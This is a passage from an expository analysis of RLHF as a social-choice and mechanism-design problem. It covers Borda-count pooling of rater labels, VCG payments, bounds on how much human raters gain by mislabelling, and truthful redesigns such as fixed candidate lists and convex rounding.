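Here $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of all raters' comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by actual win rate.

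To apply this to the three raters, we can assume there is a single prompt and each candidate model always gives its own answer to it. Comparing answers is then the same as comparing models. Raters always pick the answer they value more.

| Model | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 against Y, 1/3 against Z | 1/3 | −0.47 | 12 |
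| Y | 2/3 against X, 1/3 against Z | 1/2 | 0 | 18 |
| Z | 2/3 against X, 2/3 against Y | 2/3 | 0.47 | 14 |

Z gets the highest score because Ben and Cy both prefer it to Y. They prefer it by only 2 dollars and 1 dollar, while Ana prefers Y to Z by 7, but each comparison counts the same. A developer with unlimited labels and perfect training would therefore release Z and lose 4 dollars of welfare compared with releasing Y.

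A better fitting procedure cannot solve this problem. If X, Y and Z were worth 3, 2 and 0 dollars to Ana instead of 10, 7 and 0, she would give exactly the same labels. The totals would then be 5, 13 and 14, and Z would be the right choice. No procedure that uses only these labels can tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. They also show that pooled labels do rank responses by average value if each response's value varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other responses. Strong minority interests violate this condition. Their example is a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. An assistant trained on the pooled labels learns to leave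 the grants out, although a few users badly need the information.

They also checked the theorem by training reward models on artificial data. Responses were numbers from 0 to 1, and any response below 0.8 had a value equal to its number. Above 0.8, the value was twice the number in half of the cases and zero in the rest. The average value therefore keeps rising to 1, but the Borda count falls by about half at 0.8. The fitted scores followed the Borda count.

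### How much raters' mistakes and single labels change

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and how often they pick the option they value less partly indicates how strongly they feel. If each dollar of difference adds 0.5 to a rater's Bradley–Terry gap, Ben picks Y over Z 27 percent of the time, while Ana picks Z over Y only 3 percent of the time. Y then has the highest average win rate, 59 percent against 54 for Z, so pooling gives the right answer. If each dollar adds 1 to the gap, Ben and Cy make fewer mistakes and Z leads again, with 60 percent against 56 for Y.

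Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be when every rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Values run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow values. At $\beta=5$, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99 percent of the time. Even then, if each rater labels only one pair, any training method will achieve at most about 40 percent of the best possible average value in some populations. When $\beta$ is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the limit that applies to every method. A constraint on drift from the starting model can make the loss grow exponentially with $\beta$. These worst cases do not predict the loss in a typical dataset, but they show that collecting more labels of the same kind may not help.

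The Borda result also depends on several raters judging the same pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, say that each comparison usually gets at most one label. They prove that, under this condition, the reward model gives the highest score to any response that wins all its recorded comparisons. This supports RLHF as a voting rule but does not make the reward model maximise total value. If each of the three pairs in the example goes to one rater at random, Z wins both of its comparisons with probability 4/9, and Y does so with probability 2/9. Both theorems let every response have its own score, whereas a neural network generalises from similar responses and prompts, so neither theorem exactly describes a deployed reward model.

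### What pooling does to VCG payments

Suppose the developer knew everyone's dollar values, but used them only to compute VCG payments and still chose the model from pooled labels. Ben could reverse one label, claiming to prefer Y to Z. Y would then beat both other models, and the developer would choose it. Ben would gain 4 dollars, as in the shortlist example, because the chosen model would be worth less to him but his charge would fall by more.

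Without payments Ben would have no reason to mislabel, because honest labels already produce his favourite model. The VCG payments make his payoff depend on what Ana loses when the developer chooses Z, and he can correct the developer's mistake only by mislabelling. Like the shortlist procedure, the pooled rule is not maximal in its range. If raters may value the three models in any way, a different payment formula would not help, because a Borda count is not the kind of weighted sum that Roberts's theorem requires.

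A developer can avoid pooling by recording who gave each label and fitting a separate reward model to each rater. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated comparisons from one person reveal that person's values up to a constant, and Clarke's rule does not need this constant. The developer could then add up the separate values, as Sun and colleagues do with the reward models that groups report. The developer would need far more labels from each rater and would have to choose a sum as its objective. Sun and colleagues note that their payments do not work for objectives such as maximising the value of the worst-off group, because these objectives do not split into one term per participant.

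### The missing money scale

Separate reward models still leave the developer without a common unit, because Bradley–Terry gaps measure consistency and not money. A rater's consistency also depends on care as well as on strength of preference. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability parameter $\beta$ and multiply the reward gap by it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

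A rater with a gap of 2 and a reliability of 1 produces the same labels as a rater with a gap of 1 and a reliability of 2. To tell them apart, the developer must make an assumption, such as that all raters share one reward function and differ only in reliability. That assumption rules out the disagreement that VCG payments are meant to handle.

Rescaling everybody's rewards to the same range does not solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues scale the rewards in their model, for example so that each group's favourite response is worth 1. For Ana, Ben and Cy, this gives Y a total of 2.28 and Z a total of 2, so the developer correctly chooses Y. But if Ben's dollar values were ten times as large, Z would be the best model, with a total of 86 dollars against 72 for Y. Ben's rescaled values would not change, so the developer would still choose Y.

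Honesty would no longer be Ben's best strategy in that case. Suppose the developer converts each rescaled unit into 10 dollars when it computes payments. If Ben reports that Y is worthless to him, the developer chooses Z. His value rises by 20 dollars, while the payment he receives, which is based on the others' values, falls by about 5 dollars, so he gains about 15. The search was exact and the labels contained no noise, so Ben gains by lying because the developer's exchange rate between his rewards and money is wrong.

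Comparisons cannot supply the correct rate, so the developer would need to ask another kind of question, such as how much a rater would pay to have one model released instead of another. The developer would also have to extrapolate. A VCG payment requires values for every model that training could produce, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* stresses that comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of responses that raters compared.

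### Searching for the best language model

Even if the developer had every rater's values in dollars, it would still have to find the model with the highest total value. A network of a given size may be unable to represent some models. This lowers welfare but does not affect truthfulness, because the set of possible models does not depend on what raters report. Training may also miss the best model the network can represent. VCG payments then no longer guarantee truthfulness, unless the search is maximal in its range, meaning it always finds the best model in some smaller set that does not depend on the reports.

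PPO gives no such assurance, because the labels affect which models the training run passes through and where it ends. A rater could exploit this even in a simple search. Suppose the models are arranged in the order Z, X, Y, and the developer starts at Z and moves to a neighbouring model only if its total is higher. The totals are 14, 12 and 18, so with honest reports the search stops at Z and the developer releases it. If Ana claims that X is worth 13 dollars to her instead of 10, the reported total for X rises to 15, and the search moves to X and then to Y. Ana pays a charge of 3 dollars for a model worth 7 dollars to her, so she gains 4 dollars, whereas she would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

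Training a large network is far less predictable than this, so a rater would find it much harder to work out which false labels would help. That difficulty may protect the developer in practice, but it does not make the mechanism truthful.

Sun and colleagues tested their payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, with two simulated groups whose preferences conflicted. In one test, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. A group could lie by exaggerating its size or how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies benefited the group without payments, but with payments honesty was best in every case they tried. To save computation, they blended models trained for single objectives and picked the best blend from a finite list. The results therefore support the theory when the best model is chosen exactly from a list, but they do not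 test a training run that misses its optimum.

### Training a model without each rater

To compute the charges under Clarke's rule exactly, the developer would have to train another model for each rater, leaving out that rater's labels. With 1,000 raters, that is 1,000 training runs besides the main one.

Approximating the training runs that leave out one rater need not affect truthfulness. Each run estimates the welfare the others could reach without that rater. This estimate enters only the free term of the rater's VCG payment, which can be any amount that does not depend on the rater's own report. In the original example, the best model for Ben and Cy without Ana is Z, worth 14 dollars to them. If an approximate run found only Y, worth 11, Ana's charge for an honest report would fall from 3 dollars to zero, and her charge for getting X with a lie would fall from 12 to 9. Because both charges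 would fall by 3 dollars, honesty would still leave her 6 dollars better off than the lie.

Approximating the run without the rater changes how much the developer collects or pays out, and a poor run can even turn a charge into a payment. It preserves the rater's incentive to be honest only if the rater's labels do not affect the approximation, which rules out some computational shortcuts, such as reusing intermediate models from the main run. The developer must also estimate how much the others value the chosen model, usually by sampling its responses. Random error in that estimate makes individual payments less predictable, but if the estimate is correct on average, the error does not change what a rater can expect to gain by lying.

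### How developers use and pay for labels

According to Liu and colleagues (2026), the standard form of RLHF still fits one reward model to many people's labels, although researchers have proposed many personalised alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Developers can also replace some human labels with AI-generated ones, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes two methods for this. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against a short list of written principles, which replaces human labels for harmlessness. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an existing language model compares the responses directly.

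There is less information about how developers pay human raters. The survey notes that a platform's contracting process affects who provides the labels, and it discusses VCG-style payments as a research approach. Park and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most existing RLHF frameworks did not charge raters for their influence. Sun and colleagues present their payments as part of a possible future service. None of these works documents a labelling programme that pays raters by a VCG-type formula.

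## The view that near-truthfulness is good enough

If training comes close to the best model, a lie can improve the outcome only a little, so the liar seems to have little to gain. On this view, a developer can keep its imperfect training procedure, add VCG payments and accept that honesty is almost the best strategy. A mechanism is ε-truthful if no participant can gain more than ε by misreporting. The economist Schummer studies such mechanisms on the premise that people who have little to gain from manipulating a procedure will not bother. In models of trading and voting, Schummer finds that permitting any gain from manipulation, however tiny, gives efficient rules much more flexibility.

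The argument works only if ε is small in dollars compared with what a rater has at stake, and that depends on which step is approximate. A rater's potential gain from misreporting is comparable to their own stake when the errors are in estimating their values, but can be comparable to everybody's stakes combined when the errors are in the search for the best model.

### The gain is at most the optimality gap

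The utility formula implies that, under VCG payments, a rater can gain by lying at most the optimality gap under honest reporting. In the shortlist example the gap is 4 dollars, and each of the three raters' lies gains exactly that much.

Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, derive the same bound for any VCG-based mechanism with a guaranteed level of accuracy. Suppose the best total is $V$ and the algorithm always achieves at least $V/(1+\varepsilon)$. The largest possible gain is then

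$$V-\frac{V}{1+\varepsilon}\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,V$$

Their application is an auction of many identical units, for which they give an algorithm whose worst-case running time grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A seller who wants to halve ε therefore needs about twice the computing time. Language model training has no comparable setting that lowers ε by a chosen amount in exchange for more computing time.

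Both totals in the bound include the other raters' reports, whether true or false. If Ben and Cy exaggerated all their values tenfold, the same percentage error could let Ana gain far more than 4 dollars. To set an ε that holds whatever the others report, a developer needs both a cap on reports and a search that performs well on all reports within the cap.

In a 2004 version of the paper, Kothari and colleagues point out that VCG payments have a "self-correcting" property. If everyone else is honest, a participant's mixed total is social welfare, so a lie that benefits them must also raise welfare. Ana's lie that puts Y on the shortlist raises welfare from 14 to 18 dollars, and a developer might even welcome it if she is the only one lying.

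However, welfare can fall when several raters lie at once. The earlier search starts at Z and moves to X, and then to Y, only if each step raises the reported total. Any one rater acting alone can gain 4 dollars by adding 3 dollars to their report for X, which leads the search to Y. If all three do this at once, the reported total for X rises to 21, above the 18 for Y, so the search stops at X. True welfare is then 12 dollars, 2 less than under honest reporting. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that they bound a liar's gain but not the harm manipulation can do to the outcome.

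### The gap grows with the number of raters

Suppose 1,000 raters each value the best model at 10 dollars, for a total of 10,000 dollars. A search that comes within 1 percent of the optimum can fall short by 100 dollars, so the bound allows a single rater to gain 100 dollars, ten times what the best model is worth to them.

This can happen under a simple rule. The developer already has model A and keeps it as long as A's total reported value is at least 99 percent of the total for a new model, B. Each of 1,000 raters values A at 9.90 dollars and B at 10 dollars. With honest reports the totals are 9,900 and 10,000 dollars, so the developer keeps A. If one rater claims that A is worthless to them, A's total falls to 9,890.10 dollars and the developer switches to B. The rater's own value rises by only 10 cents, but their VCG payment rises by 99.90 dollars, the full increase in the value that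 the other 999 raters report. Any of the raters could gain this much by telling the same lie.

The developer would have to come within 0.001 percent of the optimum to keep the possible gain from misreporting below 10 cents, or within 0.0001 percent with 10,000 raters. A developer who recruits more raters to make the labels more representative therefore needs a more accurate search to keep that gain under the same limit.

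Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani (2014), in *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, face the same problem in auctions where each participant cares only about their own share. With an approximate algorithm and slightly reduced VCG charges, they show that a liar gains at most ε times their own value plus 3ε times the total value the others would get if each received their favourite outcome. They then construct a mechanism in which lying can raise a participant's expected utility by at most a small fraction, $\varepsilon_0$. This requires an ε of the order of $\varepsilon_0^5/n^4$ for $n$ participants, so doubling the number of participants means ε must be 16 times smaller. With 1,000 participants and an $\varepsilon_0$ of 10 percent, ε would have to be less than one part in a billion billion. Elbassioni and colleagues leave open whether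 a better construction exists.

For language model training, the gap has a convenient exact form. Let $R(x,y)$ be the raters' total value for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\tau$ the weight on the drift penalty, and $\pi^*$ the exact solution of the training objective described earlier, with $R$ as the reward. If the network could represent any distribution over responses, any other model $\pi$ would fall short of the optimum by

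$$\text{gap}(\pi)\;=\;\tau\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

As more raters join, $R$ grows, and the developer must raise $\tau$ in proportion to keep the same balance between values and drift. Suppose $\tau$ is 20 cents per rater and the trained model's divergence from the best one is 0.05. The gap is then 10 cents with 10 raters and, at the same divergence, 10 dollars with 1,000 raters.

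A developer would also struggle to measure this gap. For each prompt, the best achievable value of the objective is $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$, which the developer could estimate by sampling responses from the starting model. When $\tau$ is small compared with the differences in $R$ between responses, a few rare, very good responses dominate that average. If the sample misses them, the developer will underestimate the optimum and therefore the gap.

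These are worst cases, and a typical case may be much better. *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms* (2011) bounds the incentive to lie in terms of the algorithm's average performance, and illustrates the bound with data from combinatorial auctions. It argues that the incentive essentially disappears with state-of-the-art algorithms. It also proposes a sampling technique that makes a profitable lie harder to compute.

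The average matters because a rater seldom knows what the others have reported. In the example with models A and B, a rater can change the decision only if A's total lies between 9,900 and about 9,910 dollars. If the rater thinks any total between 9,000 and 10,000 dollars is equally likely, the chance of this is about 1 percent, and the expected gain falls from 100 dollars to a little under 1 dollar. That is still about a tenth of the rater's stake. This particular lie also carries no risk, because the developer never switches to B unless B is better for the group.

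The average-case argument is persuasive for auctions, where good solvers often find the exact optimum and a seller can measure any shortfall. To apply it to a training run, a developer would need evidence about the average gap, which is hard to measure for the reason just given.

### A smaller bound that fails

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, claim a bound that would solve the problem of scale. They study an auction in which households trade electricity through connected devices. The auction achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible welfare and uses payments of the VCG form. They claim that nobody can gain more than $(1-\alpha)C$ by lying, where $C$ is the most that any one participant can contribute to welfare. Because $C$ depends on the size of a single household, the bound would stay the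 same as the market grew.

The example with 1,000 raters contradicts this. The developer's rule always achieves at least 99 percent of the best total, and no rater contributes more than 10 dollars, so the claimed bound is 10 cents. But the liar gains 100 dollars. In their one-sentence proof, Shao and colleagues say that welfare splits into individual contributions of at most $C$ each. However, a VCG payment reflects the total change in all the other participants' values, so 999 small improvements add up in one person's payment. The correct bound is $(1-\alpha)V$, where $V$ is the best total. An electricity market would have the same fault if the operator kept yesterday's schedule of trades unless a new one was more than 1 percent better.

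The mistake matters because Shao and colleagues use the bound to set a fine for lying. They recommend a fine above $(1-\alpha)C/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of catching a liar. If every liar is caught, that comes to just over 10 cents in the example, but deterring the lie would take more than 100 dollars. Their detector also compares each bid with the bidder's true value, and a developer who could observe raters' true values would not need their labels.

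Shao and colleagues tested the fine on simulated traders that learn by trial and error. Most traders bid truthfully when $\alpha$ was at least 0.8 but learned to misreport when it was 0.6 or less. The smallest fine that kept traders honest fell roughly in proportion to $1-\alpha$. Both bounds predict this pattern, so the result does not favor either one.

The simulation's way of imitating an approximate algorithm also has a weakness. It computes the best schedule of trades and then scales or thins it until welfare drops to the desired fraction. If each trader's value is proportional to the quantity traded, scaling every schedule by the same factor doesn't change how the schedules rank. The procedure then picks the best of the scaled-down schedules and is maximal in its range, so VCG payments computed with the same procedure would make honesty best without any fine. Traders that still misreport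 must have some other reason, such as the way they learn.

### Errors in a rater's own estimated values

The near-truthfulness argument is stronger when the search is exact and the only error comes from inferring values from comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) analyses this case. A planner divides a resource among agents and wants to minimise their total cost. The agents cannot easily state their costs, so the planner asks each to compare pairs of allocations. An honest agent answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, while a strategic agent may answer in any way.

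The planner assumes that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the allocation, and must learn the $d$ weights. It first selects the comparisons by D-optimal design, which spreads questions over the features to minimize overall uncertainty about the weights. It needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs and can ask about the same pair repeatedly. It then fits each agent's weights by maximum likelihood, using only that agent's answers. Finally, it finds the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and computes VCG payments from the same estimates.

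With $K$ comparisons per agent, Landolt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no agent can gain more than

$$\epsilon_K(\delta)\;\approx\; d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

where the approximation leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors. An honest agent also loses at most $\epsilon_K$ by taking part, provided that some allocation costs every agent nothing. To halve the bound, the planner must ask four times as many questions.

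The number of agents does not appear in the bound on the gain, and the proof explains why. Let $c_i$ be an agent's true cost and $\hat c_i$ the planner's estimate of it from honest answers. The planner's choice after honest answers, $\hat a$, minimises $\hat c_i$ plus the others' estimated costs. Suppose a lie leads to $\hat a'$ instead. The others' estimated costs enter both the choice and the payment in the same way, so errors in them cancel. What remains is the error in the agent's own costs:

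$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\big[c_i(\hat a)-c_i(\hat a')\big]-\big[\hat c_i(\hat a)-\hat c_i(\hat a')\big]\;\le\;\epsilon_K$$

Total cost, by contrast, accumulates everyone's estimation errors, so with $N$ honest agents the chosen allocation can cost up to about $N\epsilon_K$ more than the best one. If this gap comes entirely from noise in the estimates, it can be large even when no agent has much to gain by lying. With a thousand raters, for example, slight errors in each rater's estimated values could add up to a model well short of the best.

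Landolt and colleagues assume throughout that the planner finds the exact minimum of the estimated costs. If the search can instead miss that minimum by up to $G$, the same proof gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\epsilon_K+G$$

More comparisons shrink the first term but do not change the second. For a developer training a language model, $G$ is the gap that grows with the number of raters.

The theorem is also hard to apply to reward models for other reasons. It requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons from each agent, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 55 comparisons for 10 features but about 500,000 for 1,000. The constant that the formula leaves out is also large when choices are nearly certain. If the two options in a comparison can differ by as much as 5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the bound is about six times as large as when all differences are close to zero. A developer could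 meet these conditions more easily by using only a handful of features to describe each rater's preferences, but the description might then be poor.

The paper does offer a way to find the money scale that ordinary labels lack. Landolt and colleagues have agents compare options that each combine an allocation with a payment. The planner can measure how consistently an agent's choices follow their utility by offering the same allocation with two different payments. An agent who takes the option with an extra dollar 73 percent of the time has a reliability parameter of 1. Few people would knowingly take less money, so this test may reveal little about how they choose between models. But the paper notes that in principle any two allocations would work if the payments differ. A developer could ask Ben whether he prefers Z alone or Y plus 3 dollars. His answers would help show how much money a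 point on his reward scale is worth to him.

Landolt and colleagues also consider a planner that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. It alternates between asking agents questions, paying them a fixed amount whatever they answer, and using what it has learned for increasingly long periods. Over $T$ rounds, an agent's total gain from lying grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average gain per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. A lab that regularly retrained its model with the same raters would be in a comparable position, though it would need eight times as many rounds to halve that bound.

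Their case study simulates households that adjust their heating and cooling to help balance an electricity grid. Each household's discomfort rises with the square of the adjustment in each room, at a rate drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour. The grid needs a total adjustment of 15 kilowatt-hours. To test truthfulness, the study has one household answer as though its rates were 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower than they are. The baseline is a pay-as-bid rule, which pays each household its own estimated cost. The largest gains over repeated runs with 1,000 comparisons were as follows.

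| False shift in the household's rates | Largest gain under pay-as-bid | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Households that exaggerate their costs gain a lot under pay-as-bid and hardly anything under VCG. With few comparisons, lies could be profitable under VCG too, as the theorem allows. The households are simulated and try only four lies, so the results do not show how much the best possible lie would earn. Each household also has only 15 possible adjustments, so the search is far smaller than in training a language model.

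### Noisy reward models and cheaper payments

Sun and colleagues obtain a similar bound for groups that report whole reward models. If the company's version of each reward model is wrong by at most ε on every response, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. A language model's value to a person is the average reward of its responses, so an error of at most ε per response changes that value by at most ε. The factor of 2 appears because the company may undervalue the model that is best for the group and overvalue the one it chooses. For a group of 7 people whose rewards run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 allows a gain of up to 0.7, a tenth of the maximum value a model could have for the group. As in Landolt and colleagues' theorem, the bound does not depend on the size of the other groups.

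The condition on the error is demanding because it covers every response the model could give. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses but badly wrong on strange ones, and training tends to favor strange responses with inflated scores. The formula uses the largest error, which a test on typical responses would not reveal. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum for the noisy reward models, so imperfect training adds a further gap to the bound.

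Sun and colleagues also suggest two ways to avoid some or all of the extra training runs that Clarke's rule requires. In one, the company saves intermediate models from the main run and, when calculating a group's charge, uses the saved model that is best for the other groups instead of a separately trained one. This needs no extra training, and no group receives money, but a group's report can now affect its own charge through the saved models.

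In the original example, Ana pays 3 dollars for Y because Ben and Cy would be better off with Z. Suppose the developer looks for the alternative among saved models, and Z is one of them. If Ana can choose labels that lead the run to Y without passing through Z or anything else Ben and Cy prefer, she pays nothing. Sun and colleagues argue that the link between reports and intermediate models is too complex for anyone to exploit easily. That is plausible for a large network, but they do not test it.

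The alternative is to train a separate model without each group and stop training early. Honesty is still each group's best strategy, because its report doesn't influence that run, but the company may collect less or even have to pay. Sun and colleagues prove a result suggesting a trade-off between saving computation and keeping these guarantees. For training objectives with a KL penalty, such as theirs, if a payment rule keeps honesty best, never leaves an honest group worse off and never pays anyone, it must in some cases come arbitrarily close to the exact Clarke charge. They leave open whether a computationally efficient method could meet all these conditions.

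### An experiment that was bound to favour honesty

Sun and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2 7B could be read as evidence that VCG payments work with real language models despite imperfect training. Besides the test with harmlessness and humour, the experiments included one on summaries of Reddit posts, in which one group cared about faithfulness and the other about general quality. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 each, or 7 and 3. To exaggerate the disagreement, a group reported $\beta\,r_1+(1-\beta)\,r_2$ with β above 1, where $r_1$ is its own reward model and $r_2$ the other group's. With payments, a group never did better by exaggerating in this way or misreporting its size than by reporting honestly.

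The simplified training largely guarantees this result. The company chose from a finite list of blends of two models, each trained on one group's true reward model, and nothing in the description suggests that the list depends on the groups' reports. The payments use the same list. Choosing the best option from a fixed list makes the procedure maximal in its range, so the VCG theorem already implies that honesty is best. Only errors in measuring the blends' values could have produced a different result. The experiment does give useful evidence that groups benefit from simple lies when there are no payments, since no theorem determines how much they would gain with these particular models.

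In real use, the company would have only the reported reward models to train the component models it blends. A false report would then change one of the component models, and with it every blend on the list. A group could lie to get a better compromise onto the list, just as Ana lied to get Y onto the shortlist. To test whether near-truthfulness still holds with training included, an experimenter would have to retrain the component models for each false report and measure whether any of these reports gave the group a better result than an honest one.

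### Measured gains when a generative model does the search

*Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) measures the gains from lying in a system where reports do affect what a generative model produces. Several advertisers share one banner image. Each has a public caption, such as "Pepsi can", and a private value for each unit of alignment between the image and the caption, as scored by a separate model, CLIP. The image comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The advertisers' bids steer it towards the captions of those who bid more. The system generates $k$ candidate images and selects the one with the highest total reported value. It cannot search all possible images, so it does not satisfy the conditions of the VCG theorem.

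The main measure is relative regret, the extra utility from the best bid as a percentage of the utility from an honest one. In two settings with two advertisers each, the researchers fixed one bid at 0.3 and varied the other from 0 to 1, using five candidate images per run and averaging over five runs. Regret stayed below 4 percent with Myerson payments, which are based on how an advertiser's alignment rises with their bid. With VCG-style payments under Clarke's rule, regret was mostly below 10 percent, but about ten times as large as with Myerson payments.

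They also computed regret from single runs for five pairs of advertisers under VCG-style payments. Average regret fell when they increased the candidate images from 25 to 50. With 50 images, it was below 15 percent for every pair and as low as 7 percent for some. An advertiser who would earn a dollar by bidding honestly could therefore earn up to about 15 cents more, on average, with the best bid. This may overstate the gain from bidding dishonestly, because picking the best of many noisy results favours lucky bids.

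The direction of these results supports the near-truthfulness view, since a better search left less to gain from misreporting. Their size is less reassuring for preference labelling because the regret experiments involved only two advertisers, so total welfare was never much larger than one participant's share. In the example with 1,000 raters, a 1 percent gap was worth ten times a rater's stake. The researchers tested image quality and welfare gains with up to 20 advertisers, but did not measure how regret changes as more advertisers join.

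## The view that the algorithm and payments should be redesigned

Researchers have designed approximations that can miss the optimum but still give raters no reason to lie. These approximations usually produce a worse outcome and sometimes require far more computation.

### Choosing among models fixed in advance

The simplest redesign relies on the result that VCG payments are truthful when the algorithm picks the best outcome from a fixed set. A developer could train 50 candidate models on public data or other people's labels before reading any of the raters' labels. The candidates could also be checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, if that training used none of these raters' labels. The developer would then estimate each rater's value for each candidate, find the candidate with the highest total by computing only 50 sums, release it and charge raters by Clarke's rule.

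A short list of candidates also eases the problem that preference labels have no money scale, because raters could try each candidate and say what it is worth to them in dollars. The developer must still add up the raters' separate values for each candidate and choose the one with the highest total. If it instead released the candidate that a pooled reward model scored highest, raters could again gain by labeling dishonestly to correct for the Borda count.

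The drawback is that the labels can only choose among models already on the list. A choice among 1,024 candidates carries 10 bits of information, however many labels the developer collects. If the list contains X and Z but not Y, then Ana, Ben and Cy lose 4 dollars of welfare that more labels can't recover. Nisan and Ronen ask how few outcomes a list can contain and still guarantee a given share of the maximum total welfare, but they leave the general question open. The developer can make the list more likely to include a good model by building it from a pilot group's labels. But if the same raters return for the next model, today's labels must not influence the next list, or the raters will have a reason to lie now.

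### Lotteries and convex rounding

The fixed set can also consist of lotteries over outcomes. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) applies this idea to auctions of bundles. Many approximation algorithms for such auctions first find the best solution to an easier problem in which bidders can share an item, such as by taking half each. They then round this fractional solution at random so that no item is split. The best fractional solution does not always round to the best lottery, so a bidder may gain from a false report that leads to a worse fractional solution but a better lottery.

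Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan instead search for the fractional solution whose randomly rounded result has the highest expected total value. The available lotteries don't depend on the bids, so VCG payments make honesty best on average over the random draw. Fadaei (2016) points out in *A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that this guarantee covers only risk-neutral bidders, who care about their expected utility and not how much it varies.

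The search is practical only with an unusual rounding rule. If rounding left unchanged every division that splits no item, finding the best lottery would be as hard as finding the best division. Under the paper's rule, a bidder who holds a fraction $x$ of an item receives the whole item with probability $1-e^{-x}$. Even a bidder with $x=1$ receives it with probability only $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, and otherwise nobody gets it.

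To see why this helps, suppose that each item covers some of a bidder's needs, and that the bidder's value is the number of needs covered at least once. The probability that the bidder receives something that covers a particular need is

$$1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{j} x_j\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the items that cover it. This probability rises more and more slowly as the fractions grow. The expected total is therefore a concave function, with no local peak lower than the highest one, and standard methods of convex optimisation can find its maximum. The paper calls the technique convex rounding and extends it to a somewhat wider class of values.

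The mechanism guarantees at least $1-1/e$ of the best total. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more for these bidders, even if it knows their true values, so requiring truthfulness doesn't lower the best possible worst-case guarantee. It can still lower the total a lot in easy cases. If every bidder wants a different item, an ordinary algorithm would satisfy them all, while this one discards each item 37 percent of the time.

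A developer with fixed candidate models could use lotteries without such waste. It could send each query to a randomly chosen candidate, with probabilities that depend on the reports. The raters' total value is then an average of the candidates' totals, weighted by those probabilities, and the drift penalty is convex in the probabilities. The objective is therefore concave, and the developer can optimize over all the mixtures. In practice it would have to estimate the objective by sampling responses. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan could not reconcile sampling error with exact truthfulness in their own mechanism, but they suspect that ε-truthfulness would solve the problem.

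### A test for whether any payments work

So far the payments have followed the VCG formula, but a different formula might suit a different algorithm. Cyclic monotonicity is the condition that decides whether any formula can make honesty best. Hold the other raters' reports fixed, write $r$ for a rater's list of values for the outcomes, and write $\pi(r)$ for the probabilities with which the algorithm selects each outcome when the rater reports $r$. For any sequence of possible value lists $r^1,\dots,r^K$, with $r^{K+1}=r^1$, the condition requires

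$$\sum_{k} r^k\cdot\pi(r^k)\;\ge\;\sum_{k} r^k\cdot\pi(r^{k+1})$$

Suppose several people could each have been this rater, and each holds the outcome that their honest report would produce. The condition requires that passing these outcomes around a circle never raises their total value to the group. Every truthful mechanism satisfies it because no one in the circle prefers their neighbour's outcome and payment to their own, and the payments cancel when we add up these comparisons.

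The shortlist procedure fails the test. With Ben and Cy's reports fixed, the developer chooses Z when Ana honestly reports values of 10, 7 and 0. If Ana instead valued Y at 4 dollars and the other models at nothing, Y would make the shortlist with a total of 15 and win. The first version of Ana gets nothing from Z and the second gets 4 dollars of value from Y, for a total of 4 dollars. If they swapped outcomes, the total would be 7 dollars, all of it from the first version. No payment formula can make both versions honest. If Y cost Ana over 4 dollars more than Z, the second version would lie to get Z, and if it cost her less than 7 dollars more, the first would lie to get Y.

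In 1987 the economist Jean-Charles Rochet showed that the condition is also sufficient, and his result leads to a recipe for the payments. If an algorithm passes the test, there is a convex function $U$ whose slope at $r$ is $\pi(r)$. The mechanism charges

$$p(r)\;=\;r\cdot\pi(r)-U(r)$$

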